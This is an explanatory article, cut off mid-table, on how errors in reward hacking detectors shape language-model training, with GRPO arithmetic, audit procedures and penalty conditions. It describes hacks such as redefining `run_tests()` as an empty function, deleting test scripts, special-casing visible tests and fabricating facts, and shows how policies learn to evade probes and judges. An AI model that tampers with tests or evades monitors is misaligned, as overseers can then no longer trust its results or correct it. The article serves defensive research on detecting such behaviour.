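# How errors in a reward hacking detector reshape the trained policy

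## Reward hacking detectors and their two kinds of error

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the task's designer wanted. A coding model may delete the test that exposes its bug. A medical chatbot may agree with a patient's wrong guess because the grader gives partial credit for agreement. A reward hacking detector is a classifier that examines a response, or the model's internal activity while writing it, and flags any response that looks like a hack.

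Developers can use a detector's flags only for monitoring, or they can feed them back into training, so that a flag lowers or cancels the reward. If they feed them back, the detector's mistakes affect what the model learns. The detector can flag an honest response (a false positive) or miss a hack (a false negative). The effect of either mistake depends on how training turns rewards into changes in behaviour, which is easiest to follow on a single task.

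### A coding task with tests the model can overwrite

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems from the exercise site LeetCode. Each prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the response defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real one and the real tests never run. A response that passes earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5. Nobody instructed the model to cheat, but every run without a detector on the standard set of problems ended in hacking.

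One of the problems asks for the median of two sorted lists of whole numbers, with all values between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. Consider three responses to it:

- **The ordinary solution** cuts both lists in two and moves the cuts by binary search until everything to the left is no larger than everything to the right.
- **The hack** returns an arbitrary number and defines a `run_tests()` that contains nothing but `pass`.
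- **The unusual solution** searches over values, not positions. It guesses a number halfway between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, counts how many entries lie at or below the guess, and keeps halving the range until only the median is left.

Wong and colleagues saw hacks of exactly this kind. The unusual solution is invented but realistic. It is correct and fast, but it contains two large constants copied from the problem statement and never lines up the lists, so it looks wrong to a reader checking for hard-coded answers.

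### How a flag reaches the policy

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training samples responses from it, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. Wong and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and converts each reward r into an advantage A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

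A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The same advantage applies to every token of the response, so the update cannot single out the line of code that earned or lost the points. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, notes that one variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation.

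Wong and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. These are the three above and an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests. Without a detector, their rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5. With a detector, a flagged response loses 3 points, and the advantages are as follows.

| Response | No detector | Hack flagged | Hack and unusual solution flagged | Only unusual solution flagged |
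|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Hack | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Unusual solution | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Failed attempt | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Without a detector, training reinforces the hack as much as the two real solutions. When the detector correctly flags the hack, training discourages it instead. If the detector also flags the unusual solution by mistake, that solution drops to the same level as the hack and the failure, and the ordinary solution rises from 1.00 to 1.73 even though its own reward has not changed. In the last column, the detector makes both mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards the hack and away from a correct answer.

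A flag therefore affects training only when it makes a response's reward differ from others in its group. If the detector flagged the ordinary solution as well, all four rewards would be 0.5, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The same happens when all the responses in a group are successful hacks and the detector correctly flags every one. If every response passes the tests and the detector flags only some, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether a flag subtracts 1 point or 10. The size matters when the group also contains failed attempts, because it then determines whether a flagged hack still ranks above an honest failure.

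Subtracting a penalty is one of three common ways to use a flag. The penalty may be fixed, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how hacking emerges, or it may grow with the detector's score, a version that Wong and colleagues also tried. A trainer can instead set the flagged response's reward to zero. Where rewards are only 0 or 1, this gives a flagged hack the same reward as a failure, but in the LeetCode task the hack would earn less than failed code that compiles, which still gets 0.5. The third way is screening, which drops the flagged response from the update. If the flag is wrong, the policy loses one good example under screening, whereas a penalty can push the policy away from that kind of solution.

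### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are rules. In *Countdown-Code* the model can hack only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark where coding agents can edit their own tests, flags any change to the test files. It also holds back some test cases and flags solutions that pass the visible ones but fail a hidden one. That second rule catches hard-coded answers, but it also flags some genuine attempts that miss an edge case.

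Other detectors learn from labelled examples. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on coding tasks, including a statistical classifier that uses structural features of the finished code and text classifiers that use its wording. The paper's own detector relies mainly on activation probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers inside the network while it generates the answer. One of these probes scores every token and averages the eight most suspicious scores. The network computes these numbers anyway, so the probe can raise an alarm before the response is finished, without running the language model a second time.

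A language-model judge is a second model prompted to judge whether a response is a hack. Wong and colleagues gave theirs a description of the coding environment and of reward hacking in general but left out the `run_tests()` loophole, so the judge had only the information available to a developer who has not yet found the flaw. This omission matters for a fair comparison because a developer who knew of the loophole could close it instead of detecting its use. For example, a rule that searches for a redefined `run_tests()` would catch the hack in the running example and leave the unusual solution alone, but only someone who already knew of the loophole could write that rule.

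Probes and judges produce a score, and the trainer chooses a threshold above which a response is flagged. Wong and colleagues aimed for a threshold that would flag about 5% of the honest responses in a validation set. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more of the honest responses.

### False alarms and missed hacks

A false alarm is a legitimate response that the detector flags. A missed hack is a hack that it doesn't flag, so the hack keeps its reward. On a given set of responses, the detection rate d is the share of hacks the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of legitimate responses it flags. Their difference, d − a, is Youden's index J, which equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags hacks and legitimate responses at the same rate.

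Much of the relevant research concerns verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct and should be rewarded. This research usually names the two errors the opposite way, because a "positive" is a flag for a detector but an acceptance for a verifier. When Wong and colleagues write of a 5% false-positive rate, they mean that 5% of honest responses are wrongly flagged. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training, the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts.

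| Term | Meaning | In papers on hack detectors | In papers on answer verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Legitimate response flagged | False positive | False negative |
| Missed hack | Hack left unflagged and rewarded | False negative | False positive |
| False-alarm rate, a | Share of legitimate responses flagged | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| Detection rate, d | Share of hacks flagged | True-positive rate, or recall | 1 − false-positive rate |
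| Youden's index, J | d − a | True-positive rate − false-positive rate | True-positive rate − false-positive rate |

Youden's index, J, is the same whether the terms describe a verifier or a detector. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy verifiers, defines J as the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In a detector's terms, that is (1 − a) − (1 − d), which is again d − a.

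The conversion is inexact because a verifier labels answers as correct or incorrect, while a detector labels them as legitimate or hacked. An honest attempt that fails is incorrect but legitimate. The two sets of labels correspond exactly only for responses that pass the task's own tests, where the detector's label decides whether the response keeps its reward.

### Random and patterned errors

Two detectors with the same d and a can have very different effects on training, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response deserves reward. Random errors keep the same rates throughout training. The probability of a systematic error also depends on other features of the prompt or response, such as whether the response contains a certain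 word. Systematic errors that depend on a feature of the response are patterned in the sense used here, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the error rates. An error that depends only on the prompt gives the policy less to learn from. If a detector flags every response to one problem, for example, the whole group receives the same penalty, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean.

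Suppose that two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 hacks of the median problem and each misses 100. The first misses hacks at random, while the second misses exactly the 100 that end with a friendly paragraph explaining the code. Both have a detection rate of 0.9 on this test set. During training against the first detector, no style of hacking evades detection more often than any other, so nine in ten hacks are still caught. Against the second, a hack with a closing paragraph always keeps its full reward, so the policy learns to write more of them. Once 900 in every 1,000 hacks have the paragraph, the detection rate is 0.1. A fixed test set measures the error rate only for the mix of responses it contains, and training changes that mix.

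Something like this happened to the language-model judge of Wong and colleagues. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks in runs without a detector and 29% in runs with the judge, and the judge was slightly less accurate on hacks that had them. The correlation was very weak, so these explanations can account for only a small part of the judge's misses. For a cleaner comparison, the same researchers built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real probes and judges whose measured accuracy before training was equal or higher.

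False alarms can follow a pattern too. If a detector tends to flag large constants, the policy can stop writing them, and in the median problem it may then stop searching over values altogether.

Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published error rate for verifiers comes from a fixed set of outputs. They suspect that such audits understate the errors a policy can exploit, though at the time of their survey nobody had measured this directly in training. Results from Wong and colleagues a month later support this suspicion. Judges that looked about equally good on a fixed set lost different amounts of accuracy once a policy was training against them. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), mathematical corrections for noisy rewards require the error rates, but an analysis of systematic errors requires their shape.

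### Ingenious solutions and hacks

All of this assumes that someone can tell which responses are hacks. Often they can, as when a function contains only `pass` and so solves nothing. But whether a response is a hack depends on what the designer intended, and designers do not write down everything they intend.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes a reinforcement learning controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it used coils meant for another purpose, and the strain might eventually have broken the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The controller met its written objective but violated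 an unwritten requirement that any engineer would have taken for granted. Flagging it would therefore be a false alarm if hacking is judged by the written objective alone, and a correct detection if unwritten requirements also count.

Another account in the collection describes a legitimate result that looked more like a hack. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments from a limited set of parts. He believed those parts could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but a week later the program had found ten-dimensional entanglement. A detector built on his expectations would have flagged this result, because a seemingly impossible score in a simulator looks like a bug exploit. After days of discussion, Krenn established that the program had rediscovered a genuine technique from the early 1990s that he had not known. Flagging it would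 have been a clear false alarm, because the definition of a hack was not in doubt and only the expert's knowledge was incomplete.

Coding tasks produce many disputes like the tokamak one. One of the five categories Wong and colleagues use is for responses that solve the problem correctly but also overwrite `run_tests()`. They keep these separate from reward hacks proper, which must fail the real tests. Jiang and colleagues train their detector to recognise any attempt, whether or not it was needed or worked, because they think training should discourage failed attempts too. Their data include 150 cases, nearly all of them programs that solve the hidden tests but also contain special branches for the visible inputs. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed. Their file rule flags this, but they do not count it as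 reward hacking and suspect a habit of tidying up. In nine of their 154 problems the tests were at fault, for example because they accepted only one of several valid answers, and they concede that most of the judge's supposed errors on those problems were defensible.

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on what the developer counts as a hack, so the developer has to settle that definition before counting errors. If a hack is a response that earns its reward without doing the intended task, then a correct solution that also overwrites the tests is legitimate, and a flag on it is a false alarm. A developer who wants to eliminate even attempts to tamper with the tests would count the same flag as correct.

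## Measuring the detector's error rates before and during training

Once a developer has settled what counts as a hack, they can estimate the proportions d and a by auditing a sample of responses, which means using a trusted method to check whether each one is a hack. For code, the auditor runs the real tests where the response cannot interfere with them, and then reads the program. For medical advice, the auditor may have to be a physician. An audit takes far more work than a flag, so the main decision is which responses to audit.

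### The audit procedure

The sample should consist of responses to the training prompts from the policy being trained, because error rates measured on other data can be badly off. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on general examples of deceptive text and chose thresholds that would flag 5% or 10% of the honest examples in such data. On their own programming problems, the 5% threshold flagged 9.6% of honest responses and the 10% threshold flagged 39.7%.

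A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several thousand responses from the current policy and run the detector on all of them.
2. Separate the flagged responses from the unflagged ones, and audit a random sample of each.
3. Scale the two results up to estimate d and a, with intervals.
4. Note what type of solution each legitimate response uses, and calculate a for each type.
5. Repeat with fresh responses as training proceeds.

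For the third step, let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. Let p be the share of audited flagged responses that turn out to be hacks, and q the same share among audited unflagged responses. Then

d = F·p / (F·p + U·q)

a = F·(1 − p) / (F·(1 − p) + U·(1 − q))

Estimating q, which appears in both formulas, requires auditing unflagged outputs as well as flagged ones, even though nearly all unflagged outputs are legitimate. A detector that catches 90 of 100 hacks and one that catches 90 of 1,000 both produce 90 correct flags, so an auditor who reads only flags cannot tell them apart.

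Gabor and colleagues ran into this limit on their benchmark. People reviewed all 27 problems that a language-model judge, a held-out test or the file-edit rule had marked as suspicious. There were too many remaining solutions to read, so the researchers spot-checked some and assumed that the rest were legitimate. A hack that every method missed would therefore count as legitimate, and they describe their hacking rates as a lower bound.

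Running several detectors narrows this gap only if they miss different hacks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading judge models were worth about two independent votes. Randomly sampling unflagged responses doesn't depend on which hacks the detectors miss.

### Why most early flags are wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common hacking is, as well as on the detector. If h is the share of responses that are hacks, then

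share of flags that are correct = d·h / (d·h + a·(1 − h))

Take a detector with d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, and run it on 10,000 responses.

| Responses that are hacks | Hacks flagged | Legitimate responses flagged | Flags that are correct | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 1 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 500 |

The detector has the same error rates in every row, but when only 1% of responses are hacks, about 85% of the penalties fall on honest work. In the LeetCode task of Wong and colleagues, the model did not hack before training, so every penalty that shaped the policy in the first steps was a false alarm.

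While hacks are still very rare, the share of all responses that the detector flags is almost exactly a, so measuring a takes only enough audits to confirm that hacks are rare. Wong and colleagues suggest that the first 15 to 20 training steps could be used this way to set a threshold. With their 256 responses per step, 20 steps give 5,120 responses.

### How many responses to audit

Suppose an auditor checks n legitimate responses picked at random, and the true false-alarm rate is a. The estimate will fall within a margin w of the truth 95% of the time if

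n = 1.96² · a · (1 − a) / w²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 1,800. A margin of two points needs about 460.

The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt usually are not. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between the errors a verifier makes on eight responses to one prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, an auditor who checks all eight responses to each prompt needs 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7 times as many responses, or about 8,600. Checking only one response per prompt avoids this increase.

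Auditing flagged and unflagged responses separately can further reduce the number of checks needed. In the 1% row of the table, the detector has already sorted 10,000 responses, so the auditor mainly needs to find what share of the 585 flags are wrong. If the responses are independent, checking 300 of those flags is enough to estimate a to within about half a percentage point.

The detection rate d is much harder to estimate early on. Suppose the auditor also checks 300 of the 9,415 unflagged responses. Only 10 of the 9,415 are hacks, so the auditor will probably find none and estimate d as 1. But finding none in 300 is also compatible with a true share of up to 1%. At 1%, the detector would have missed 94 hacks, and its detection rate would be only 0.49.

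A developer can estimate the detection rate better by first training a policy without the detector and collecting its hacks. Wong and colleagues built their validation data partly from the finished policies of three such runs. About 400 hacks are enough to estimate a detection rate of 0.9 to within three percentage points, but the estimate applies to hacks from those earlier runs, which may differ from those that appear when the detector is in use.

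Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most among unflagged responses. If an auditor wrongly calls 1% of legitimate responses hacks and audits all 9,415 unflagged responses, they would count about 104 missed hacks instead of 10, and d would appear to be 0.46 instead of 0.9. A second auditor should therefore recheck every apparent miss.

Rare types of solution need to be sampled separately. Suppose that 2% of legitimate solutions to problems like the median one search over values, and that the detector flags 54% of these but only 4% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, which looks harmless. A random audit of 1,800 legitimate responses would include about 36 of the unusual solutions, enough to notice a 54% rate but too few to measure a modest one. For example, two false alarms among 36 are compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 18%. Measuring a 5% rate for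 this type to within one percentage point would take a random audit of about 90,000 legitimate responses.

It takes less work to search the sample for solutions of the rare type, or to write some deliberately, then confirm that they are correct and run the detector on them. If the detector flags none of 60, its false positive rate for that type is very probably below 5%. Solutions written by people may differ from the policy's own, so this check can reveal large problems but doesn't replace an audit.

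Only responses that pass the tests lose a deserved reward when the detector flags them, and the same arithmetic applies to this group. The untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time on the standard problems of Wong and colleagues, so only about 360 of 1,800 audited legitimate responses would be working solutions. The margin of error for those alone is more than two percentage points.

### Published error rates

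Few published evaluations give both d and a, and those that do often include few hacks. Gabor and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 308 programs written by two coding agents. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable parameter, and missed no hack that the reviewers knew of. Across all problems, including those with faulty tests, it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate programs and missed 2 of 12 hacks (16.7%). With so few hacks, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 5% to 45%.

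They compare this with results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on longer and more complex tasks. The miss rate on those tasks was also 16.7%, but the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. METR found hacking in 2.3% of the runs it studied. At those rates, only about 30% of flags would be correct.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested a combination of six statistical detectors on agents that play Atari games, control simulated robots and navigate grids. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. These figures imply that they also flagged about 6% of the episodes without hacking. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking, detectors with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be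 correct in about 12% of their flags.

The study also covers 13,091 episodes that the experts did not label. The researchers counted one of these episodes as hacking when at least three of the six detectors agreed. They note that this is circular, and they calculate accuracy only from the expert labels.

The table below lists detection and false-alarm rates from these studies. It includes two probes that Wong and colleagues tested on their programming problems, one trained on general deception data and one on hacks from the same task.

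| Detector | Tested on | d | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge (Gabor and colleagues) | 308 programs, 12 of them hacks | 83% | 1% |
| Six combined detectors (Shihab and colleagues) | 2,156 game and control episodes | 82% | about 6% |
| Probe trained on deception data, threshold meant for a = 5% (Wong and colleagues) | Programming problems | 51% | 9.6% |
| Same probe, threshold meant for a = 10% | Programming problems | 88% | 39.7% |
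| Probe trained on hacks from the same task (Wong and colleagues) | Programming problems | 92% | about 6% |

The last probe does well, but only a developer who already has plenty of examples of the hack can train one like it.

Longer and subtler hacks are harder to detect. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built TRACE, a test set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them benign. The conversations average 26 turns and cover 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

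The researchers define this measure as macro-F1, which is not the share of hacks caught, despite the measure's name. It is the average of two scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising benign conversations. Each score combines the share of verdicts that are right with the share of cases found. On this test set, a coin flip would score about 50%. A judge that caught one hack in eight with no false alarms would score about 45%, although it would be far more useful in training. The researchers found that Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this judge. Every flag it raised on single conversations was correct, but it missed most hacks. A developer can't recover d or a from macro-F1, and should therefore ask for both rates.

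The comparison between single and grouped conversations is still relevant to GRPO training, which already produces a group of responses to each prompt that a judge could compare. Deshpande and colleagues found that increasing the group from one conversation to five gave most of the gain, and that ten added little. They also found that judges identified hacks better when most of the group was benign. A judge that compares responses may therefore identify hacks less well as hacking spreads, even if the hacks stay the same.

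Judges' accuracy also depended on the type of hack. They named the type fairly reliably when it was visible in the code, as with altered tests, but did much worse when they had to understand the context, as with leaked information or misused tools. They often accepted a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted it. The detection rate for one type of hack is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, so d should be broken down by type, as a is.

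### How the rates drift during training

The detector's error rates can change because the policy adapts to that detector or because the policy gets better at the task.

The clearest evidence for this comes from outside training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's wrong solutions often had visible flaws such as contradictions, while the stronger model's tended to be consistent throughout. Correct solutions by stronger models were slightly more likely to be accepted.

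False alarms depended more on the problem than on the model that solved it. Judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, according to figures quoted by Gupta and Joshi. Zhou and colleagues traced part of this to judges that solve the problem themselves and get it wrong, a mistake found in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems. If a training run moves on to harder problems, the false-alarm rate may therefore rise even if nothing else changes.

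These experiments compare different models, while a training run changes a single one. They also study wrong answers, which are not the same as hacks. An empty `run_tests()`, for example, is just as easy to spot when a stronger model writes it. The results apply best to hacks that look like honest work, such as a plausible but invented fact.

Wong and colleagues observed a drop of this kind during training. In one of their tasks, the model writes short biographies and learns to make up facts because detail earns extra reward. Their probe caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to prepare it, but only about 30% of those that appeared when hacking took hold. Before training, it had also flagged about 32% of legitimate biographies. If that rate stayed the same, Youden's index fell from 0.36 to roughly zero, and flagged biographies were about as likely to be hacks as unflagged ones.

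A detector's error rate does not always drift during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical task in which a judge awarded credit for meeting listed criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend. In another study they cite, incomplete tests for simple Python problems accepted some incorrect programs, but this error did not grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi still regard drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a trusted reference.

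Accuracy measured before training is a rough guide to how training will go. In one experiment in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was at the start, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy predict little. A trained verifier called xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on fixed answers, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Wong and colleagues also got different results from similarly rated judges. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved only 12.7%.

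The developer therefore has to repeat the audit, and the flag rate alone can't show when. If 6% of responses are hacks, d is 0.9 and a is 0.05, the detector flags about 10% of responses. If hacking later rises to 50% while d falls to 0.15 and a stays the same, the detector still flags 10%.

A small audit of unflagged responses would reveal the change. Fewer than 1 in 100 of them are hacks in the first situation and almost half are in the second, so a sample of 20 from the second would contain about nine. Such samples are far too small to measure d precisely, but they are quick enough to take often. Frequent checks matter because hacking can spread quickly. In Shihab and colleagues' games and control tasks, it emerged gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%, sometimes within 10 to 20 episodes. A larger audit is worth the effort at the start and end of training, and whenever a small one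 finds an unexpected hack.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train with imperfect verifiers. Most of it carries over directly to hack detectors:

- **The detector:** its identity, version and settings, and how often it fails to return a usable verdict.
- **Its errors:** both error rates, or Youden's index with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The report should also say whether the errors are random or systematic, and include attempts to fool any detector that is itself a model.
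- **The training run:** the reward from a trusted check alongside the reward used in training, results for the final and the best checkpoint, and the variation between repeated runs.
- **The evaluation:** results for more than one family of models, broken down by problem and category.

They also ask researchers to release the individual verdicts and the code. For a hack detector, the developer should add the written definition of a hack, the threshold, and the results for each type of solution. The developer should also report how many unflagged responses were audited, because a report of no missed hacks means little if nobody looked for them.

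## Calculating whether the penalised reward still favours hacking

Once an audit has estimated d and a, a developer can calculate whether the penalty is large enough to make honest work yield more reward than hacking. The result also depends on how often honest work succeeds, so a detector with the same error rates can be good enough for easy problems but inadequate for hard ones.

### The condition for a fixed penalty

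Suppose that a response earns R if it passes the tests and nothing if it fails, and that the trainer subtracts λ from every flagged response. Suppose also that hacks always pass. A share d of them lose λ, so a hack earns on average

R − λd

An honest attempt passes with probability s, the solve rate. The detector flags a share a of honest attempts whether or not they pass, so an honest attempt earns on average

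Rs − λa

Honest work pays better if the second quantity is larger than the first. Rearranging gives

λ(d − a) > R(1 − s), or λJ > R(1 − s)

The left side is the extra penalty that a hack receives on average compared with an honest attempt. The right side is the extra reward that a hack receives on average because honest attempts sometimes fail.

GRPO compares each reward with the group mean, which lies between the two averages, so training tends to favour whichever behaviour has the higher average.

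A detector that is better than chance (J above 0) is therefore not enough on hard tasks, where honest attempts usually fail. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, the penalty equals R, and the detector catches 85% of hacks and flags 5% of honest attempts, a hack still earns 0.15R on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.05R.

The table gives the penalty at which hacking and honest work pay equally, as a multiple of R.

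| Solve rate | J = 0.9 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.6 | J = 0.4 | J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 35% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On paper, a large enough penalty can compensate for any detector with J above 0, though it also makes each false alarm more costly.

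Reward that hacks and honest attempts both earn, such as credit for code that compiles, cancels out of the comparison. If a hack earns less than a correct answer, or sometimes fails, the first R becomes H, the hack's average reward before penalties, and the condition is λJ > H − Rs.

In the medical task of Wong and colleagues, for example, a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, and a wrong one that matches the patient's wrong guess earns 0.5. The researchers call agreeing with the patient a suboptimal strategy, since a correct answer earns twice as much. But on their standard questions the untrained model was right only about 25% of the time. If the patient's guess doesn't affect that rate, an honest attempt earns about 0.25 on average, half as much as agreeing with a wrong guess. On their easier questions the model was right 56% of the time, so an honest attempt would earn slightly more than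 agreeing, even without a detector.

### When a flag sets the reward to zero

If a flag cancels the reward, a hack earns R(1 − d) on average and an honest attempt earns Rs(1 − a). Honest work pays better if

1 − d < s(1 − a)

Only false alarms on passing responses matter here, so the developer should measure a on passing responses. The rule has the same effect as subtracting R from the reward for flagged responses that pass and leaving the reward for flagged failures unchanged.

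Setting the reward for flagged responses to zero favours honest work at lower solve rates than subtracting the full reward R from every flagged response. If the detector flags 90% of hacks (d = 0.9) and 10% of honest responses (a = 0.1), honest work earns more than hacking on average when its solve rate is above 11%, compared with 20% under the subtracted penalty. With d = 0.7 and a = 0.3, the thresholds are 43% and 60%.

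However, the trainer can't make the deterrent stronger. On a problem that the policy never solves, honest attempts earn nothing and every undetected hack earns R, so hacking has the higher expected reward unless the detector is perfect. A penalty above R/J would remove the incentive to hack even on these problems.

Partial credit for honest failures can also remove the incentive to hack. If a flag cancelled the whole reward in the LeetCode task, including the 0.5 points for compiling, then with d = 0.9 and a = 0.1 a hack would earn 0.35 points on average and an honest failure would earn 0.45.

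### Simulated detectors in the coding experiment

Wong and colleagues made this comparison for their LeetCode task. They trained the model for 400 steps without letting it reason before answering, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds that changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct responses, or if the policy collapsed and solved fewer than half as many problems as the untrained model. The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for passing.

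For their simulated detectors, whose errors are random, 90% accuracy means that d = 0.9, a = 0.1 and J = 0.8. Such a detector leaves the average hack with 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. The researchers compare this with about 1.25 points for trying to solve the problem, using the average solve rate of about 35% at the time when hacking took hold:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The paper describes the false alarms as penalties on 10% of correct attempts, but the average reward of 1.25 follows only if 10% of all honest attempts are penalised. With penalties on 10% of correct attempts alone, the average would be about 1.45.

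The same calculation gives the other rows below. The 20% column uses the solve rate before training.

| Detector accuracy | J | Average hack | Honest attempt, s = 20% | Honest attempt, s = 35% | Solve rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.55 | Never |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.05 | Never |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20% |
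| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 0% |

With the 90% detector, hacking and honest work earn exactly the same reward at the start of training, and honest work earns more once the policy has improved. With the 70% detector, hacking earns about twice as much reward as honest work even at a solve rate of 35%. At 50% accuracy, the detector flags hacks and honest attempts equally often, so the penalty does not reduce the gap in reward between them.

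The results follow the same order. Wong and colleagues found less hacking and better performance on test problems as the simulated detectors became more accurate, and they write that performance "aligns with the expected value of hacking". This is fairly weak confirmation of the calculation, since almost any theory would predict better results from more accurate detectors. The calculation can predict which behaviour the average reward favours, but not how many of ten runs will hack.

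The same calculation applies to the real detectors, using error rates measured before training. For the probe trained on deception data, J was about 0.41, so honesty has the higher expected reward only if the solve rate is above 59%. For the Qwen3 235B judge, which caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest responses, the threshold is 36%. Most runs against either detector ended in hacking. The policies learned to evade both detectors, but with the probe, the penalty was too small to favour honesty from the start, and with the judge it was borderline.

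### Problems the policy cannot solve

An average solve rate can hide a strong incentive to hack. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the solve rate on each problem is what matters. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 65% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The 90% detector seems good enough at the average solve rate of 35%. But on the harder half, an honest attempt earns 0.35 points and a hack earns 0.8, so training encourages hacking there, and the policy may start hacking on the easier problems too. The penalty would have to exceed 3/0.8 = 3.75 points to remove the incentive from every problem, including those the policy never solves.

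Jiang and colleagues tested this situation. They trained Qwen3-8B on 200 programming problems and on copies of them with visible tests that require a wrong answer, so only a hack can pass. Passing earned 1 point. The penalty was λ times the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, so the average scores of hacks and honest attempts replace d and a. Without a penalty, 82% of passing solutions to held-out problems were hacks. Setting λ = 10 reduced this to 3%.

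Weaker penalties provide a better test of the calculation. The researchers compared two probes. One reads the model's activations while it writes the code, and the other, a "self-report" probe, reads them after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. The table combines the researchers' reported average scores with an assumed solve rate of 30% on the ordinary problems, close to what policies achieved under strong penalties. The last two columns show what share of the passing solutions to held-out problems were hacks.

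| λ | Probe | Average hack | Honest attempt, ordinary problem | Honest attempt, impossible problem | Hacks, steps 20–120 | Hacks, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
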